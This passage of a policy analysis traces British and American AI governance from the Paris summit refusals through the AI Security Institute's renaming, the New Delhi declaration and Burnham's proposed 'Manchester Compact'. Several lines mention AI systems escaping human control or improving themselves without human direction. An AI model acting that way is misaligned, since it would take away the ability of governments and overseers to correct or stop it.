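### Whether Britain followed Washington

The two governments refused on the same day. The BBC noted that Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time, and that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with his new administration. Tennison wondered whether the British government objected to anything in particular or simply wanted to please Trump and American investors. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain was motivated both by a wish to align with the United States and by an older preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

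A Downing Street spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US," and said the decision was about Britain's own interest. Some of what Britain did supports that denial. It signed other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, which was a low priority for Washington. And while Vance feared too much regulation, the British spokesperson complained that there was too little clarity on governance and too little on security threats.

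Still, a government that wanted to please Washington might well have given a reason that would not embarrass it at home, and the public evidence cannot rule this out. Tasioulas and colleagues suggest more than one motive, which fits the facts better than either simple obedience to Washington or complete independence.

### Britain's renamed institute

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the change as a hint that Britain would follow the United States in pursuing innovation without much regulation. It reported that the institute would shift its focus from bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" to cybersecurity and crime.

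The announcement supports only part of that. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* does drop bias and freedom of speech from the institute's subjects, but it also says the institute will concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) explained the new name the same way in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later.

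The examples in the announcement all involved people misusing AI, and the absence of any involving an AI system escaping control gave some cause for concern. The AI Security Institute's later work suggests that it did not abandon the subject. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

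### The signatures in New Delhi

A year after Paris, Britain and the United States endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The official list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund.

That was a return to the summit process, but not to a focus on safety. The declaration does not use the word "safety". It has a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", which recognises the importance of security, technical solutions and voluntary industry-led measures. The declaration also leaves out human rights and gender equality, which the Paris signatories had included, and describes its main initiatives as voluntary.

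The two governments thus signed a text with even less on safety than the one they had refused. Their signatures, like their refusals in Paris, are a poor measure of how seriously they took the risks.

### American policy in late 2026

In September 2026, Trump dismissed technology leaders' calls for AI regulation, as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. The headline of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates that the companies would police themselves.

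In November Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working on them with Democrats, provided regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), said it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the harmful side of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

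These remarks concede more to safety than Vance did in Paris, but the objection to binding rules is the same. American spending also suggests a limited commitment to safety. The American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

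Britain's position changed more clearly. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, now prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the world was close to a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four aims:

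- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

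The plan supplies much of the practical detail that the British government had found missing in Paris. But it only modestly supports the reason the government gave then, because it came 21 months later and after a change of prime minister. Wildeford's forecast has held up better. Days after the Paris summit, he warned against concluding that safety concerns were obsolete, and he expected opinion to be quite different again in 2026.

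Burnham has so far asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but has not announced a legal requirement that they accept it. The G20's members, including the United States, would also have to agree to the compact.
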